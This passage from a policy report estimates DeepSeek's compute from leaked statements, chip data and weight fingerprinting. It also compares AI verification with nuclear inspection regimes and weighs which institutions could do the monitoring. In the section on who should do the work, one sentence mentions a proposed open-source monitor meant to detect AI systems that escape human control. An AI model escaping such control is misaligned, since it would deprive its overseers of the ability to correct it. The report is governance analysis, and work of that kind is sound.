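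Liang was speaking privately, which makes his figures more credible than those in a press release. But he was also telling investors that a shortage of compute was holding DeepSeek back, so he had some reason to understate the fleet's size. He said that training a model as big as the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked the Huawei figures against chip specifications and the likely demand for DeepSeek's services. He found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference. For training he estimated eight or ten to one, which would make the 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. He concluded that the chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its later-stage training, but he found no evidence that V4's main training run had been done on them.

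Evidence about that run came from the model's published weights. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) describes how researchers recovered traces of those numbers from the weights. The traces in both versions of V4 match Blackwell chips. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. From the larger version's size and training data, Unemployment Labs estimates that the run took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000.

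This supports the official's claim about the chips with evidence that anyone can check. It only shows which chips DeepSeek used to start the model, though it is natural to infer that the same chips trained it. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether DeepSeek broke the law, since the company could have rented them abroad. The Inner Mongolia claim still rests on an undisclosed source. Satellite images would help little, because 2,500 Blackwells need only about 5 MW.

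Converting everything to H100e removes much of the apparent conflict.

| Claim | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s (暗涌Waves) | Parent company's supercomputer | About 3,200 |
| 2,048 H800s (DeepSeek) | One training run | About 2,000 |
| 50,000 Hopper chips (SemiAnalysis) | Chips DeepSeek could use in early 2025 | About 24,500 |
| 50,000 H100s (Wang) | All chips | 50,000 |
| 20,000 "H generation" equivalents (Liang) | Holdings in May 2026 | About 20,000, if he meant H100s |
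| 16,000 Huawei chips (Liang) | An allocation, possibly included in the row above | About 10,000 |
| 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells (Unemployment Labs) | One training run | 5,000 to 6,300 |

A reasonable combined estimate for mid-2026 is 20,000 to 40,000 H100e. The low end assumes that Liang's figure covers the whole fleet. The high end assumes that DeepSeek still had everything SemiAnalysis counted, and adds the Huawei allocation and the Blackwells. DeepSeek had far more compute than the V3 paper led people to think, but still far less than its American competitors. Even 40,000 H100e is less than 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

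### Was American intelligence surprised?

Senator Warner said DeepSeek caught the agencies off guard in January 2025. He sees classified reports as vice-chair of the committee that oversees the agencies, so his account is stronger evidence than most. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, notes that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and infers that the agencies hadn't warned them what DeepSeek had achieved.

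Plenty of information about DeepSeek was public before the alarm. Chinese media had profiled the company in 2023, and its home city, Hangzhou, ran the country's largest voucher scheme for buying compute, worth up to $34 million a year. The 10,000 A100s had been public knowledge for more than 18 months. In November 2024, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The V3 paper had been out for about a month when the alarm came.

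Some of this is hindsight. Many Chinese start-ups received flattering profiles, and if an agency had warned about all of them, its readers would soon have ignored it. Nobody could have predicted from a chip count how good R1 would be. The best early evidence was DeepSeek's earlier models, which anyone could test. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024, so at least part of the government knew it existed.

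Officials can also be surprised by something their analysts have already written down. Without the classified record, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies lacked the facts, misjudged them or failed to get anyone to listen. The public evidence best supports a failure of warning, but little of it concerns intelligence collection. So much was already published that the main problem was probably not a shortage of secrets that more spies could have fixed.

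The government did better with V4. The official described the Blackwells about two months before the model came out and nearly nine months before the analysis of the weights. That kind of warning was missing in January 2025, though one success from an unknown source doesn't prove that the system has improved.

### How nuclear inspectors combine their sources

In nuclear arms control, states have combined declarations, inspections, open data and intelligence for more than fifty years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how this worked.

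Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and its location to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors visit the declared sites, where they check many containers quickly to catch large thefts and measure a random sample precisely to catch small ones. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

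Even false declarations are useful, because a state has to keep its lies consistent. Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006 and told the IAEA it was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. A chip register could reveal similar contradictions, such as between a company's stated use for its servers and what it told the seller.

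Inspecting declared nuclear sites did little to find undeclared ones. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under the standard inspection agreements. After Iraq came close to a bomb in the early 1990s, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, under which inspectors can ask to visit almost any location. The inspectors still depend on national intelligence agencies to suggest where to look. The agencies need the inspectors too, because other governments have little reason to believe an accusation based on secret evidence from an interested party.

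Baker finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol was in force, but says it has hardly been tested against secret weapons work. Resolving doubts can take a long time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared material or activities.

Each source of information is also a check on the others. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) divides the sources into state reports, inspectors' findings, and everything else, including open sources. For open sources, the IAEA has a database that collects news, trade announcements and scientific papers twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their assigned countries. Of the tools discussed in detail,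 Krawec rates this database the easiest to copy for AI, because it needs nobody's permission. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware is rated the hardest, because no international body has the power to demand one.

The first treaties limiting American and Soviet missiles, signed in 1972, relied on satellites and other national technical means because Moscow regarded inspections as a cover for spying. From 1987, the two countries exchanged lists of missiles and their locations, then checked them with satellites and a yearly quota of 10 to 28 inspections. Some treaties required each side to display its missiles to the other's satellites, sometimes by opening a roof. At three missile plants, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked what came out of the gates without going inside. Monitors at a chip factory could similarly count the chips leaving it without learning how they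 are made.

### Where AI differs

The first difference is that a large AI training run could fit between inspections. The IAEA inspects sensitive nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. A site with 200,000 H100e at 30% utilisation could do well over 10^26 FLOP between two monthly visits, enough to train a model above California's threshold, so inspectors would need instruments that stay in the building.

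Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable measure of how much material matters. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Critics think that figure is too high, but the amount needed doesn't fall every year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability does. An AI treaty would therefore have to revise its limits regularly. A trained model can also be copied overnight, unlike a missile that inspectors have counted.

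The politics also differ. Most states that accept IAEA inspections have no nuclear weapons and have promised not to build any. The United States and China lead in AI and intend to keep using it, so their position is closer to that of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In AI, much of what inspectors would see belongs to private companies. Countries with nuclear industries similarly feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. The nuclear powers helped ease that fear by volunteering their own civilian plants for inspection, so that other countries' industries would not be at a disadvantage.

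Baker concludes that verifying AI rules could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers develop secure ways to check chips and governments start with a limited system they can expand. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Engineers are still far from having secure ways to check chips.

### Who should do the work

A government could give the job to an intelligence agency, which can see secret and open evidence together. The Cipher Brief article recommends this for the United States, with a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center built from an existing office under the director of national intelligence. The center would analyse all sources, plan collection and deal with companies. The article also recommends loosening rules that treat a simple conversation with an American company as foreign intelligence collection.

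An intelligence agency's estimates are hard for outsiders to correct and hard to use in public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this among the main disadvantages of relying on national intelligence. American companies may also hesitate to share their figures with an intelligence agency, particularly if they have foreign customers.

A civilian technical office is better suited to handling company reports than an intelligence agency. It can publish its methods, hire engineers without requiring all of them to hold security clearances, and use legal powers that courts supervise. CAISI already has relationships with the leading American developers. But a civilian office can't recruit a source in Beijing, and it may never learn that an intelligence agency has evidence contradicting its estimate unless some of its staff are cleared to read classified reports.

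An international body has the most credibility with other governments, and it isn't necessarily expensive. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and the organisation that runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear tests spent about $100 million in 2020. That network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, even though the treaty it was built for has never come into force. An AI body could also begin work before a treaty. But it would be slow and could see only what its members allowed.

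*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international monitor that wouldn't have to wait for governments. It would be a federation of groups using open sources, independent of AI developers and initially funded by philanthropists. National AI safety institutes would connect it to data that companies keep private. The monitor is meant to detect AI systems that escape human control, so it would need different specialists to count chips. Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources alone can't detect such escapes in real time or with high confidence.

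If a state mainly wants to know where it stands, the civilian office should keep the central estimate, and a small cleared team should compare it with secret reports. The office could maintain two versions and publish one so that outside experts could find mistakes in it. Intelligence agencies would collect what nobody else can and suggest where to look. If a secret source pointed to an unknown data centre, for example, the office could buy a commercial image of the site for a few thousand dollars. It could show that image to Congress, an ally or Beijing without mentioning the source. The cleared team would have to record that the search began with a tip, so that nobody treated the tip and the image as two independent discoveries.

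An international body is worth its delays once states have an agreement that needs verifying, because a government accused of cheating will dismiss a rival's estimate, however good it is. National offices would still have to supply most of the body's leads, as intelligence agencies do for the IAEA.
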